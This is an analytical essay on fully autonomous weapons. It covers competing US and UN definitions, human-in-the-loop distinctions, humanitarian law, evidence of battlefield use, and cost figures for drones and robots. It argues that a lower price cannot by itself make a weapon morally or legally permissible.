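# Fully autonomous AI on the battlefield, and why cost does not settle whether to use it

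## What a fully autonomous weapon is, and what is in dispute

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack a target without further human intervention. It is fully autonomous when no one approves the individual attack or supervises it with the power to stop it. It may fly, drive, float or stay in place. It does not need advanced artificial intelligence, since a sensor and a fixed rule can be enough. A drone with a lot of AI software, on the other hand, may still need a soldier's command before it strikes.

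Armies want these weapons mainly because they keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to an operator and react faster than people can, but also because they require fewer soldiers. Opponents object to letting a machine make decisions about killing. Governments have argued about the weapons for more than a decade in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN-backed treaty whose members decide by consensus. In November 2026, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV, they agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

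### Identify, select, engage

An attack is a series of steps that soldiers call a kill chain. A sensor detects something, a person or a program identifies it as, say, an enemy truck, one truck out of several becomes the target, and a weapon fires at it or flies into it. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traced how the US military gave machines more and more of these steps: tracking possible targets, pointing them out to operators, ranking them, timing the shot, and homing in. Almost every modern guided weapon has some autonomy in this sense, so the important question is which steps the computer performs.

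Two official definitions of an autonomous weapon are nearly the same. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines it as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". ("Engage" means attack.) The wording dates from 2012, except that the 2023 edition dropped "human" before "operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that this made no difference, because the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person. The *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft dated 18 December from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), defines the weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks.

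The extra verb in the Geneva draft matters less than it seems, because the directive already defines selecting a target as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. How much "selection" involves is still disputed, and Sari (2026) wrote a working paper on that term alone.

The word "and" matters more, because a weapon has to perform all three tasks by itself to meet the Geneva definition. A bill before the U.S. Congress, S.4697, instead says "identify, select, or engage", which on its face would cover a missile that only steers itself to a target a pilot has picked. A rule that uses "or" would cover a large part of the guided weapons that armies have used for decades.

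People always make some decisions before an autonomous weapon is used. A technician loads a description of the target, and a commander picks the area. The Geneva experts wrote that a weapon still counts as autonomous when a person has set the parameters of its targets. The same is true under the directive, which has a middle category of semi-autonomous weapons that attack only individual targets or specific groups an operator has selected. A weapon that attacks only a particular formation of enemy tanks selected by an operator is semi-autonomous, but one that attacks whatever tanks of a certain model it finds is autonomous.

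The two texts differ on supervision, at least in their explicit wording. The US definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. The December draft has no clause on supervised weapons, though it allows states to exclude certain types of system later.

The harder difference between the definitions is whether the user's intention counts. Under the American definition, a homing missile still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that its seeker will find only the chosen target. The Geneva group moved the other way as it revised its draft during 2026. On the last day of its final session, in September, the chair told delegates that the definition rests on what a system is capable of, and that the group had considered wording based on a system's purpose but had not adopted it. (This comes from a machine-made United Nations transcript, not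 an official document.) On that reading, a government cannot take a weapon out of the category by promising to limit its use. The chair did distinguish between attackers choosing a group of targets themselves and a machine choosing targets from within a class.

These differences have practical consequences. In the United States, if a weapon counts as autonomous, three senior officials must approve it before formal development and three must approve it again before it is fielded, unless an exemption applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit such weapons. In Geneva, the definition determines which weapons any future rules would cover, so a state that wants few restrictions has good reason to want a narrow definition. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, listed the definition among the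 main disagreements between governments. In July 2026, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still found no agreement on what the term means.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe the human role in an attack as being in, on or out of the loop. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, gives the usual definitions. With a human in the loop, the weapon uses force only after a person authorizes it. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without waiting for permission, but a person supervises and can override it. With the human out of the loop, nobody authorizes the attack, supervises the weapon or intervenes.

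A weapon with a human on the loop is therefore autonomous, but not fully autonomous. The terms also describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. A crew might switch the same air-defence gun from firing only with their permission to firing by itself, and a supervised drone continues unsupervised if its radio link fails, unless its makers have programmed it to break off the attack. Even when humans are "out of the loop", people still launch the weapon and choose where it goes, for how long, and what it treats as a target.

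### What people confuse with full autonomy

Remote control moves the soldier away from danger but leaves the decision with him, so the absence of soldiers at the front doesn't show that a weapon is autonomous. In late 2025, armed Ukrainian ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days. An article in The Cipher Brief correctly describes the robots as standing in for infantry, but operators controlled them from safe places and had them reloaded every 48 hours.

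A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets but does not fire on them. Ukraine's Avengers platform analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets and decide which ones to use scarce munitions on. Whether they can properly validate that many is a serious question about human control, but it is separate from whether the software attacks by itself.

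Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen. It is popular because jamming tends to cut the operator's link to the drone as it gets close. Most casual talk of "autonomous drones" probably comes from this unaided final approach.

Supervised defence against incoming missiles and drones is much closer to full autonomy. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor finds and destroys Russian drones in the air without a person approving each interception, because in a mass attack the approvals would come too late. Under the definitions above, it is an autonomous weapon, but not a fully autonomous one so long as someone supervises it and can stop it. The Department of Defense exempts such systems from its special senior review when an operator supervises them, they attack equipment and not people, and they defend a base, vehicle or vessel at close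 quarters against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. This exemption is easier to accept than a general one because an incoming drone has no crew, the defended area is known, and delay can itself kill people.

### Four test cases

A landmine explodes when someone steps on it or drives over it, perhaps years after it was laid, with no human in the loop or on it. It shows that a weapon can be entirely free of human control with almost no intelligence. Whether a mine "identifies" and "selects" anything is doubtful, since a pressure plate reacts to weight and cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. The Department of Defense directive excludes mines, so the question does not arise there. The December draft from Geneva has no such exclusion, so whether it covers mines depends on how broadly one reads those two verbs.

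A loitering munition is a flying warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. Suppose one carries a receiver for the signals of enemy air-defence radars. The crew launches it without knowing which radar will switch on, if any does. When the munition detects a signal that matches one on its list, it dives at the source. This is an autonomous weapon under both definitions, because the crew chose only the type of target and left the munition to select the particular radar. If the crew sent it against one known radar, with no other within reach of the receiver, the same munition could count as semi-autonomous under the American rules. Loitering munitions are not new. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), has separate sections on loitering weapons, air-defence systems and robotic sentry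 guns.

The third case is a small attack drone whose operator sees an armoured vehicle on a screen and locks on to it. Two hundred metres from the vehicle, jamming cuts the link, and the software keeps tracking the vehicle and steers into it. Although nobody can call the drone back after the link is cut, it is semi-autonomous in the American scheme and falls outside the Geneva definition, because a person identified and selected the vehicle and the drone only engaged it. The Senate bill would probably cover it because of the word "or". The classification changes if the drone loses the vehicle behind a barn and then attacks a similar one on the far side, because the software has then selected the target.

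The fourth drone flies to a square on the map with instructions to attack any vehicle it finds there. This is an autonomous weapon under every interpretation. "Any vehicle" is a general class, and the Department of Defense does not accept a class as a specific target group; the chair in Geneva said much the same. The drone is fully autonomous if no one is watching over a working link. It differs from the drone in the third case in its software and orders, but it may well use the same airframe, camera and explosive, and cost about as much.

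### Three legal rules

International humanitarian law governs how armies may fight, regardless of who started the war. Its duties fall on states and people, not on machines, and the GGE on LAWS included this point in the December draft. Three of the law's rules recur throughout the debate.

The principle of distinction permits attacks only on military targets. The *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying only civilians. A weapon sent to destroy the bus while soldiers are using it hits a protected object if it arrives after that use has ended. Fighters who are wounded or surrendering are also protected, although they may look much the same to a sensor as they did before.

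Proportionality forbids an attack that would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the expected military gain. An army may destroy a supply truck on an empty road, but not in a queue outside a crowded hospital if destroying one load of rations would kill dozens of patients, even though the truck is a military target in both places.

Precautions are the steps an attacker can feasibly take to spare civilians. For example, if a drone crew is targeting a truck near a hospital and can wait ten minutes to strike it after it has driven away, they should wait.

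All three rules depend on facts that can change up to the moment of impact. With a fully autonomous weapon, a person may have last checked those facts at launch, and the judgment made then has to stay true until the strike. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. That restriction would allow the radar-hunting munition but not the drone looking for any vehicle. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues for a more permissive view, that distinction limits where, when and how armies may use these weapons but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. The ICRC is not asking for a ban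 on every autonomous weapon either, so the disagreement is about people as targets and about objects whose status can change.

### What armies use in late 2026

Published accounts of actual use seem to conflict. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to growing reports of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) states outright that countries are already developing and using weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. But in March the Congressional Research Service described such systems as not yet in widespread development, and the article in The Cipher Brief, which is mostly about Ukraine, calls full autonomy rare. The article says that in most systems an operator remains in or on the loop, and autonomy is used for terminal guidance, navigation through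 jamming and collision avoidance.

Much of the disagreement arises because writers use different definitions. A supervised interceptor counts as an autonomous weapon in use, so AFP's sentence can be true even if hardly anyone has deployed a weapon without a supervisor.

The evidence that full autonomy is rare is still thin. The Cipher Brief piece is an opinion article and gives no count. In the November story that WFTV carried, the Associated Press cited activists who said that drones able to strike independently had been used in some select instances but not rolled out widely. The AP did not claim to have confirmed this. The activists' account carries some weight because they campaign against these weapons and have no obvious reason to play down their spread. Better evidence would be hard to get, because investigators may be able to tell from a drone's wreckage what its software could do,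 but not whether somebody approved the strike. There is good evidence that autonomy is common in parts of the kill chain, but the claim that full autonomy is rare is only the best available judgment. It may not stay true for long, because Ukraine is short of soldiers and the stated ultimate goal there is full drone autonomy, with a near-term aim of letting operators work from anywhere in the country.

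Armies have barely begun to use fully autonomous weapons, though most of the parts are already in service. The dispute is over whether an army may use a weapon that selects and attacks its targets with no person approving or supervising the attack. It is also over whether cost affects the answer at all, if such a weapon does the work of soldiers or crewed weapons for much less money.

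## The argument from cost and its figures

The argument from cost is the claim that states should use autonomous weapons because they deliver military effect for less money than soldiers or crewed weapons. In steps, it runs:

1. Soldiers are expensive.
2. Machines do the same work for less.
3. A state should buy the cheaper of two means to the same military end.
4. So a state should use autonomous weapons.

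Prices can support or undermine the first two steps. The third is a judgment about what states ought to do, and whether a saving can justify a way of killing is a separate question from how big it is. Autonomy appears only in the fourth step.

*Drones are cheap, soldiers are not*, a 2014 article in The Conversation, argues that many of the usual complaints about drones, including doubts about their legal status, are "second-tier issues" compared with the savings. It reasons that a country that pays less for each mission gets more military power out of the same economy, so its planners will tend to treat good intentions about restricting drones as secondary. The article compares this to the 14th century, when the cheap English longbow made the expensive mounted knight redundant.

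Al-Qaeda's strategy, according to the article, was to bleed the United States to bankruptcy, and against an enemy like that, a cheaper way of fighting is a form of defence. Mayer, of the US Military Academy, pointed out in *Ethical Issues Raised by the Increasing Deployment of Autonomous, Computer-Driven Military Technologies* (2017) that the money saved could also go to other public needs, but he attached the condition that missions go at least as well as before. He wanted officials to seek agreement on the "cost savings (if any)" and to be open about their test results.

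The 2014 article's main example is the MQ-9 Reaper, an American attack drone that cost $6.48 million, against nearly $91 million for an F-35 fighter. An hour of flight cost $3,250 for the Reaper and $16,500 for the F-35. Total operating costs were much closer, at about $3 million a year for the Reaper and almost $5 million for the F-35, presumably because a Reaper spends more hours in the air. The comparison is doubtful because the two aircraft do different jobs. The Reaper also isn't autonomous. According to the article, a typical mission uses two pilots, a ground station and a secure data link, all included in the hourly price. The example therefore shows that a remotely piloted aircraft can be cheaper than a crewed one, but it is not direct evidence about autonomous aircraft.

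### What a soldier costs

Estimates of the yearly cost of an American soldier in Afghanistan differ by more than a factor of two. The Fiscal Times' *How a New Army of Robots Can Cut the Defense Budget* (2013) gave the Pentagon's estimate of $850,000 and said some independent experts put it as high as $1.2 million. The Conversation used $2.1 million for 2012, without a breakdown. Government Executive's *No Robots in TRICARE* (2005) gave a lifetime cost instead, quoting a New York Times report that put the median at about $4 million per soldier and said a robot might cost a tenth of that or less.

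The annual figures probably differ because estimators counted different costs. An estimator can add up a soldier's pay, food, fuel and transport, or divide the war's total cost that year by the number of soldiers there. The second method gives a larger figure, which rises when troops leave faster than bases close.

The argument depends on how much the state stops spending when a robot replaces one soldier, which neither average quite measures. This amount is less than the average because the runway and the field hospital stay open for everyone else. The robot also needs its own transport, power and spare parts.

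Care for veterans adds to the cost. The Conversation reported seven injuries for each death in Iraq and Afghanistan, compared with 2.3 in the Second World War, because medicine now saves people who would once have died. A soldier with several severe injuries needs about $136,000 of health care a year, or $6.8 million over 50 years, and some will need it for longer. The article put future medical spending on veterans of the two wars at $836.1 billion, while The Fiscal Times expected only tens of billions. The two estimates may cover different groups of veterans, kinds of care or numbers of years.

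The larger total comes to about $536,000 per veteran, or some $11,000 a year over 50 years. This is based on roughly 1.56 million veterans, since more than 780,000 people, half of the veterans of the two wars, had filed disability claims by late 2012. This is a serious cost that a comparison of this year's budgets would leave out, since The Conversation puts its peak 30 years after the fighting. It depends heavily on whether soldiers were in danger, and less on who or what chose the targets.

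### The TALON comparison

Another version of the argument compares the Pentagon's $850,000 figure with the price of a TALON, a small tracked robot built for bomb disposal. Strange Horizons, a science-fiction magazine, described the armed model, SWORDS, as a metre-tall robot with a machine gun and a price of $230,000. The first three went to Iraq, but the programme lost its funding almost as soon as they arrived, and they were never authorised to fire. The comparison therefore relies on a robot that was remote-controlled rather than autonomous and that did not become a working substitute for a soldier.

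Suppose anyway that one robot can replace one soldier for as long as it lasts. A year of the soldier's costs buys 850,000 ÷ 230,000 = 3.7 robots. If the army loses robots faster than that, it spends more on them than it saved on the soldier. The break-even life of a robot is

365 days × (price of robot ÷ annual cost of soldier) = 365 × (230,000 ÷ 850,000) ≈ 99 days.

If a soldier costs $1.2 million a year, the robot has to last 70 days, and at $2.1 million it has to last only 40. The result therefore depends a great deal on the estimate of a soldier's cost, which nobody agrees on, and just as much on how long a robot survives in places where infantry get shot. Three robots that never fired provide no evidence about how long that would be.

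This calculation favours the robot because it leaves out the costs of repair and development. Developing SWORDS took years and millions of dollars, which would add little to the cost of each robot if spread over ten thousand of them but could exceed the purchase price if spread over three. The calculation also assumes that a metre-tall gun on tracks does everything a soldier does, including searching a house and talking to the people who live there. A robot that does half of a soldier's work has to last twice as long to break even.

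The biggest omission is the operator's cost. If each robot needs one soldier nearby to steer it, and that soldier also costs $850,000 a year, the robot saves nothing. If the operator costs half as much, the break-even life doubles to about 198 days.

### Cheap drones and expensive missiles

The current case for cheap weapons rests far more on drones than on robot infantry. According to The Cipher Brief, one-way attack drones start at $400, and Ukraine set aside $2.8 billion in 2025 to buy millions of them. American prices are higher. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the US Army plans to buy about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each.

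At these prices an army can afford to lose a lot of drones. Ferguson, in *Ghost in the Machine*, cites an estimate by a British think tank, the Royal United Services Institute, that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023. If each had cost $400, the losses would have come to $4 million a month. Many surely cost more, but losing $230,000 robots at the same rate would cost $2.3 billion a month.

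Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, said in a video reported in Fox News' *War Secretary Hegseth highlights US 'Drone Dominance' push for mass adoption* that the United States cannot afford to shoot down cheap drones with $2 million missiles. Military planners express this as a cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side spends on an attack or a defence divided by what the other side loses. A $2 million missile fired at a $100,000 drone gives a ratio of 20, which is very bad for the defender. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that $100,000 drones have been destroying radars worth many millions. If such a radar cost $5 million, the attacker's ratio would be 0.02.

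The cost ratio can mislead in defence because it leaves out the value of what the missile protects. Spending $2 million to stop a drone from hitting a barracks full of people is worthwhile, whatever the drone cost. Cost becomes a problem when the attacker can keep sending drones after the defender has run out of missiles or money, and a cheap interceptor is then plainly better than an expensive one. That advantage comes entirely from the lower price, so the ratio would be the same if a person approved every shot, as long as the approval came in time.

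### The $54 billion request

The largest figure in the debate is the $53.6 billion that the Pentagon requested for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Congress has not agreed to the request. The group oversees the Pentagon's development of drones and other uncrewed systems. Task & Purpose put the group's funding for the year before at $225.9 million, so the request is about 237 times as large.

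Some of that jump is due to accounting. A Pentagon official told the site that the request combines all of the department's uncrewed efforts, including maintenance and training, and that DAWG would have up to five years to spend the money. The money is also not mostly for weapons that choose their own targets. Military Times lists $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion to defend against them, $13.5 billion to deliver supplies under attack, $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel, and $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy". The last item, the only one with autonomy in its name, is about 8 percent of the total.

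The administration wanted to fund much of its defence plan through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* includes the $53.6 billion in a $350 billion reconciliation package. Military Times treats the roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money that Hegseth asked for in October as separate from the budget request. MeriTalk is more likely to be right, since *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) also reported that a large share of the $350 billion was for drones and other autonomous systems.

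Congress has offered far less. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved a defence bill with $1 billion for DAWG, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*, and called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill came out in November with an additional $3 billion for the group, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee complained that the Pentagon had committed only half of its previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. These objections are about how the administration budgets and have little to do with whether machines should select targets.

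Neither bill is law. In late November Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, called reconciliation "dead", according to a news report reposted on VoteWiser's *Christopher Coons* page. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reported that Congress had passed none of its 12 annual spending bills by 30 November. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that on 3 December Senate leaders were preparing a package around another stopgap, and that the full-year defence budget was still undecided.

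The request shows that the Pentagon wants these weapons, but it is weak evidence that they would save money. A cheaper weapon saves money only if the state gives up the expensive one. The Senate committee's bill fully funds a pay rise for service members and adds $4.1 billion for 25 more F-35s, more than it adds for DAWG. But Smith reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that the department would consider cutting costly conventional weapons to protect its cheap autonomous ones if reconciliation failed.

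Ferguson's history gives another reason for doubt. In 2008 the United States had 1.5 million people on active duty and a base defence budget of about $480 billion. By 2024 it had 1.28 million and was requesting $895 billion. These figures show that having fewer soldiers doesn't by itself reduce the budget. Since they aren't adjusted for inflation and budgets grow for many reasons, they aren't evidence that machines made the military more expensive.

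### Cost per hit

A drone's price is a poor measure of its value unless one also knows how often it hits. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the average cost of a hit is the price of one drone divided by the hit rate. A $400 drone that hits one time in ten costs $4,000 per hit.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, has the most useful public figures. Drones that a person pilots all the way hit their targets around 10 to 20 percent of the time. With what CSIS calls autonomous navigation, which includes terminal guidance, the rate rises to around 70 to 80 percent. The software keeps working when jamming cuts the radio link, and it makes up for a pilot's lack of skill.

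CSIS describes this as a three- to fourfold increase in strike success, but its own rates imply an increase of between 3.5 times (from 20 to 70 percent) and 8 times (from 10 to 80 percent). CSIS also reports that units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which fits the wider range better.

Suppose the guidance module adds $100 to the price of a $400 drone. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical drone that never misses.

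| Drone | Price | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted all the way | $400 | 10–20% | $2,000–4,000 |
| With terminal guidance | $500 | 70–80% | $625–714 |
| Fully autonomous, perfect | $500 | 100% | $500 |

Terminal guidance saves between about $1,290 and $3,380 per hit. The assumed module price of $100 hardly matters, because even with the least favourable pair of hit rates, 20 and 70 percent, the module could cost $1,000 before the saving disappeared.

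The hit rates are less certain than the arithmetic. CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the software, and its rates are round numbers, not the results of a controlled trial. It adds that precision is "not very high" and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a reasonable radius of the target, so a hit may leave a tank working. Attempts are also not independent. If a strong jammer covers a trench, the ninth piloted drone will probably fail for the same reason as the first. But the improvement is so large that guidance would pay for itself even if the rates were well off.

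None of it requires a fully autonomous weapon. CSIS found that people still made the decisions to attack, and Breaking Defense (2025), reporting on the study, stressed that Ukraine was still far from having killer robots.

### What autonomy itself saves

Remote control already takes the soldier out of the line of fire. In December 2024, according to CSIS, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and small drones but no infantry. The machines cleared mines and fired machine guns while people steered them from a distance. An army that does this avoids most of the deaths, injuries and decades of veterans' care that make soldiers expensive, and a person still chooses every target.

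Full autonomy can then save only the remaining costs of the operator, the data link, and the drones lost to jamming. The Senate committee's bill can be used to estimate the operator's cost roughly. It provides $202.9 billion for the pay and benefits of service members, which is about $159,000 for each of the 1.28 million on active duty. This estimate is too high because some of the money goes to reservists. If a robot steered by an operator at home replaces a soldier who costs $850,000 a year in Afghanistan, remote control saves about $691,000 a year before subtracting the cost of the robot and its link. Removing the operator saves the other $159,000. Remote control therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the possible saving on people, and more if one operator can look after several robots.

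The Reaper figures support the same conclusion. Switching from the F-35 to the Reaper saves $13,250 per flying hour. A Reaper flying hour costs $3,250 in total, so removing the pilots, ground station and data link couldn't save more than that, and would save much less because the aircraft would still need fuel and maintenance.

By the table's figures, replacing a small drone that has terminal guidance with one that never misses would save $125 to $214 per hit. Real autonomous drones would save less, because they would sometimes fly into decoys or wrecks, and the software and sensors needed to pick out a target would probably cost more than those needed to follow one.

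Operator pay matters more here because it can be large next to the price of a $400 drone. If an operator who costs $159,000 a year launches 1,000 drones a year, or about three a day, each launch costs $159 in labour. Including that labour, a hit costs $2,795 to $5,590 with a piloted drone, about $824 to $941 with terminal guidance, and $500 with the perfect autonomous drone, which has no operator. Terminal guidance still provides at least four-fifths of the total saving. Ukrainian pay is lower than American pay, which makes the share added by full autonomy smaller. Guidance software also makes operators cheaper to train. CSIS reports that learning to use drones with autonomous features now takes between 30 minutes and a day.

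A defender of full autonomy can fairly reply that remote operators are not always safe. Many Ukrainian operators work close enough to the front for Russian units to hunt them, and The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week. Replacing these operators with autonomous systems would save lives as well as wages. But a longer control link would also save lives by letting operators work farther from the front, and Ukraine is aiming for that in the near term.

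Where jamming blocks every link and the operator can't see the area well enough to choose a target, terminal guidance has nothing to lock on to, and a remotely controlled drone is useless at any price. An autonomous drone might still find something to attack there. Cost per hit doesn't measure the value of an attack that cheaper kinds of drone can't carry out.

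## Why a saving cannot make a weapon permissible

The third step of the argument from cost is that a state should buy the cheaper of two means to the same military end. This is sensible advice only if the state may use either of them. If two robots clear a road of mines equally well and one costs half as much, the army should buy that one. But guarding and feeding prisoners of war is expensive, while shooting them would cost almost nothing and free the guards to fight. An army still may not shoot them, however much it would save.

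So the third step needs to say that a state should buy the cheaper of two *permissible* means. A state can use cost to choose between permissible means, but a lower cost cannot make a means morally or legally permissible. A means is morally permissible if an army does no wrong by using it, and legally permissible if using it breaks no law.

This argument leaves open whether autonomous weapons are permissible. If they are, a low price is a good reason to buy them. But someone has to show, on grounds other than price, that they are permissible.

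### The premises

The claim rests on three premises:

1. Some ways of fighting are wrong because of what they do to people.
2. Lowering the price of a weapon, with everything else unchanged, does not change what it does to people.
3. The money saved is not the kind of benefit that can outweigh the wrong.

Few people dispute the first, since almost everyone agrees that armies may not shoot prisoners or attack civilians on purpose.

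A lower price is better, almost by definition, if nothing else changes. But something else usually does, because armies buy more of a weapon when it is cheap. If a drone kills a bystander once in every thousand attacks, and its low price leads an army to launch ten times as many attacks, the army will kill ten times as many bystanders.

The price of an alternative can matter too. Suppose an army can destroy an ammunition depot only with an unguided rocket, which it expects to kill four civilians who live next to the depot. Firing it may be permissible if the depot is important enough. If a guided rocket that would spare the civilians cost the same, firing the unguided one would be much harder to justify. But if the guided rocket cost $50 million, the army might have no duty to buy it. Whether the army may fire the unguided rocket therefore depends partly on the price of the guided one. This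 qualification matters most where the law requires only what is "feasible".

Critics mostly attack the third premise, because money can save lives. If that is right, a saving might outweigh a wrong after all.

### Changing only the price

We can find out whether price decides a question with a reversal test, which means changing only the price and seeing whether the answer changes.

Suppose a supporter of autonomous weapons has to choose between two drones (the numbers are invented). The ordinary one costs $500 and kills ten civilians in a thousand attacks. The autonomous one costs $1,000 and kills two. Over a thousand attacks, the army would pay an extra $500,000 to spare eight civilians, or $62,500 for each. That is less than half a year of health care costs for an American soldier with several severe injuries. Most supporters would surely choose the safer drone, especially those who favour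 autonomy because they expect it to protect civilians. Hardly anyone would accept a drone that attacks anyone who moves, even if it were half the price of the ordinary one or free.

The supporter would give up the safer drone if it cost enough. At $500,000 per drone, sparing one civilian would cost about $62 million, and a state could save far more people by spending that money elsewhere. So price affects how much safety a state must buy beyond the minimum, but it can't excuse the $250 drone, which falls below that minimum regardless of price.

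The test shows what people believe, and they could be mistaken. A determined utilitarian might accept the $250 drone if the money could be used to save enough lives elsewhere. But anyone who rejects the drone already thinks something other than price decides whether an army may use a weapon.

The Conversation treated legal doubts about drones as secondary to the savings and described a historical "pattern of cost-trumping-all". One of its examples was the machine gun, a simple and cheap design that changed European military doctrine in a few years. This pattern may well describe how armies choose weapons, but it doesn't show that they were entitled to use everything they chose.

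Opponents of autonomous weapons can also make the mistake of arguing from cost. Heather Roff-Perkins, a political scientist writing on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, argued that these weapons would cost too much. She pointed to the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Program, which spent $1 billion on projects such as autonomous land vehicles and ended in 1993 without meeting its goals. Aegis, a naval weapons system begun in 1968, was still receiving development money more than forty years later. She expected costs to stay "astronomical" because states would constantly need better weapons than their rivals.

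This is a fair reply to someone who says that robots save money, but it is a poor basis for a ban, since anyone who relied on it would have to drop the ban once the weapons became cheap. Small attack drones have since become very cheap, so the prediction looks wrong for them, though it may still hold for large systems. Low prices do not resolve her other objections. She doubted that the machines would work under jamming and cyberattack, and she thought states mainly wanted an advantage without risking their own troops. A Russian deputy prime minister she quoted wanted war robots "so that our boys do not die". People can debate whether that motive justifies the weapons without knowing what they cost.

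### What the Nuremberg judges allowed

After the Second World War, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Wilhelm List and other German commanders for crimes in occupied countries. In this case, known as the Hostages Trial, the defendants pleaded military necessity. The tribunal agreed that necessity allows an army to use any amount and kind of force to defeat the enemy "with the least possible expenditure of time, life and money", but only "subject to the laws of war" (United Nations War Crimes Commission, *The Hostages Trial*, 1949).

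The judges treated saving money, like saving lives, as a legitimate military aim, but made both subject to the law. On this view, a commander can't justify breaking a rule by showing that it saved his own soldiers, let alone his government's money.

List's case was partly about a saving in troops. As resistance grew in Yugoslavia and Greece, he repeatedly asked for more troops. The German High Command refused and demanded harsher measures against the population. The tribunal found that the High Command had insisted on intimidation and terror "as a substitute for additional troops". It held that armies must obey international law "even if it results in the loss of a battle or even a war". An occupier without enough soldiers could limit its operations or withdraw from all or part of the country.

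The same tribunal acquitted another general, Lothar Rendulic, of wantonly destroying the Norwegian province of Finnmark as he retreated. The rule forbade destroying property unless the necessities of war urgently required it. The judges decided that Rendulic could honestly have believed the destruction was urgently necessary, even though the danger he feared turned out not to exist. He could rely on necessity because this rule had an exception for it, unlike the rules that protected the lives of civilians. Whether a practical consideration such as money counts therefore depends on the wording of each rule.

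The judgment is an imperfect authority. It concerned an occupation, not a type of weapon, and the tribunal also held that a commander could shoot hostages as a last resort. In a foreword to the same volume, the United Nations War Crimes Commission (1949) printed a criticism of the hostage ruling as "retrograde". But the condition that necessity cannot override the laws of war doesn't depend on that ruling, and the judges imposed it even though they gave commanders so much freedom.

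### Does money count in what is feasible?

The duty to take precautions leaves some room for practical limits. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military. The next clause requires them to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods of attack, so as to avoid civilian harm or at least minimize it. Before the protocol, according to Queguiner, lawyers based the duty on custom and a broad reading of older conventions.

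Neither clause mentions money. A post on the ICRC's blog (2021) describes feasibility as what is practically possible and Article 57 as a compromise between military and humanitarian considerations. This leaves open whether something possible but very expensive counts as feasible.

Lawyers have argued about this mainly in relation to precision weapons, which cost more than unguided ones but can spare people near the target. Supporters of a duty to use them argue that the clause on choosing weapons would achieve little if an attacker could always cite the price as an excuse. They also argue that an army with guided bombs in its depot can use them, so using them is feasible. Opponents argue that a duty would burden rich and poor armies unequally, and might discourage states from buying precision weapons that they would then have to use every time. A commander may also need to save a scarce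 guided bomb for a later target.

The best argument for holding back a guided bomb is that the commander won't have it next week, when the target may be beside a school. The state has already paid for the bomb by the time of the attack, so price matters only indirectly, by determining how many guided bombs there are. A commander with only six has a reason to save some that a commander with thousands lacks.

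The 2015 edition of the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual took a permissive view of which precautions are feasible. A contributor to Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, objected that it let a commander skip a precaution that created a risk to the mission or to his own forces. He argued that this allowed the military to kill civilians whenever taking care had any military disadvantage. Even the wording he quoted was about risks to the mission and to troops, not about saving money. In a later post on the site, another writer welcomed a revised manual with a much longer section on precautions.

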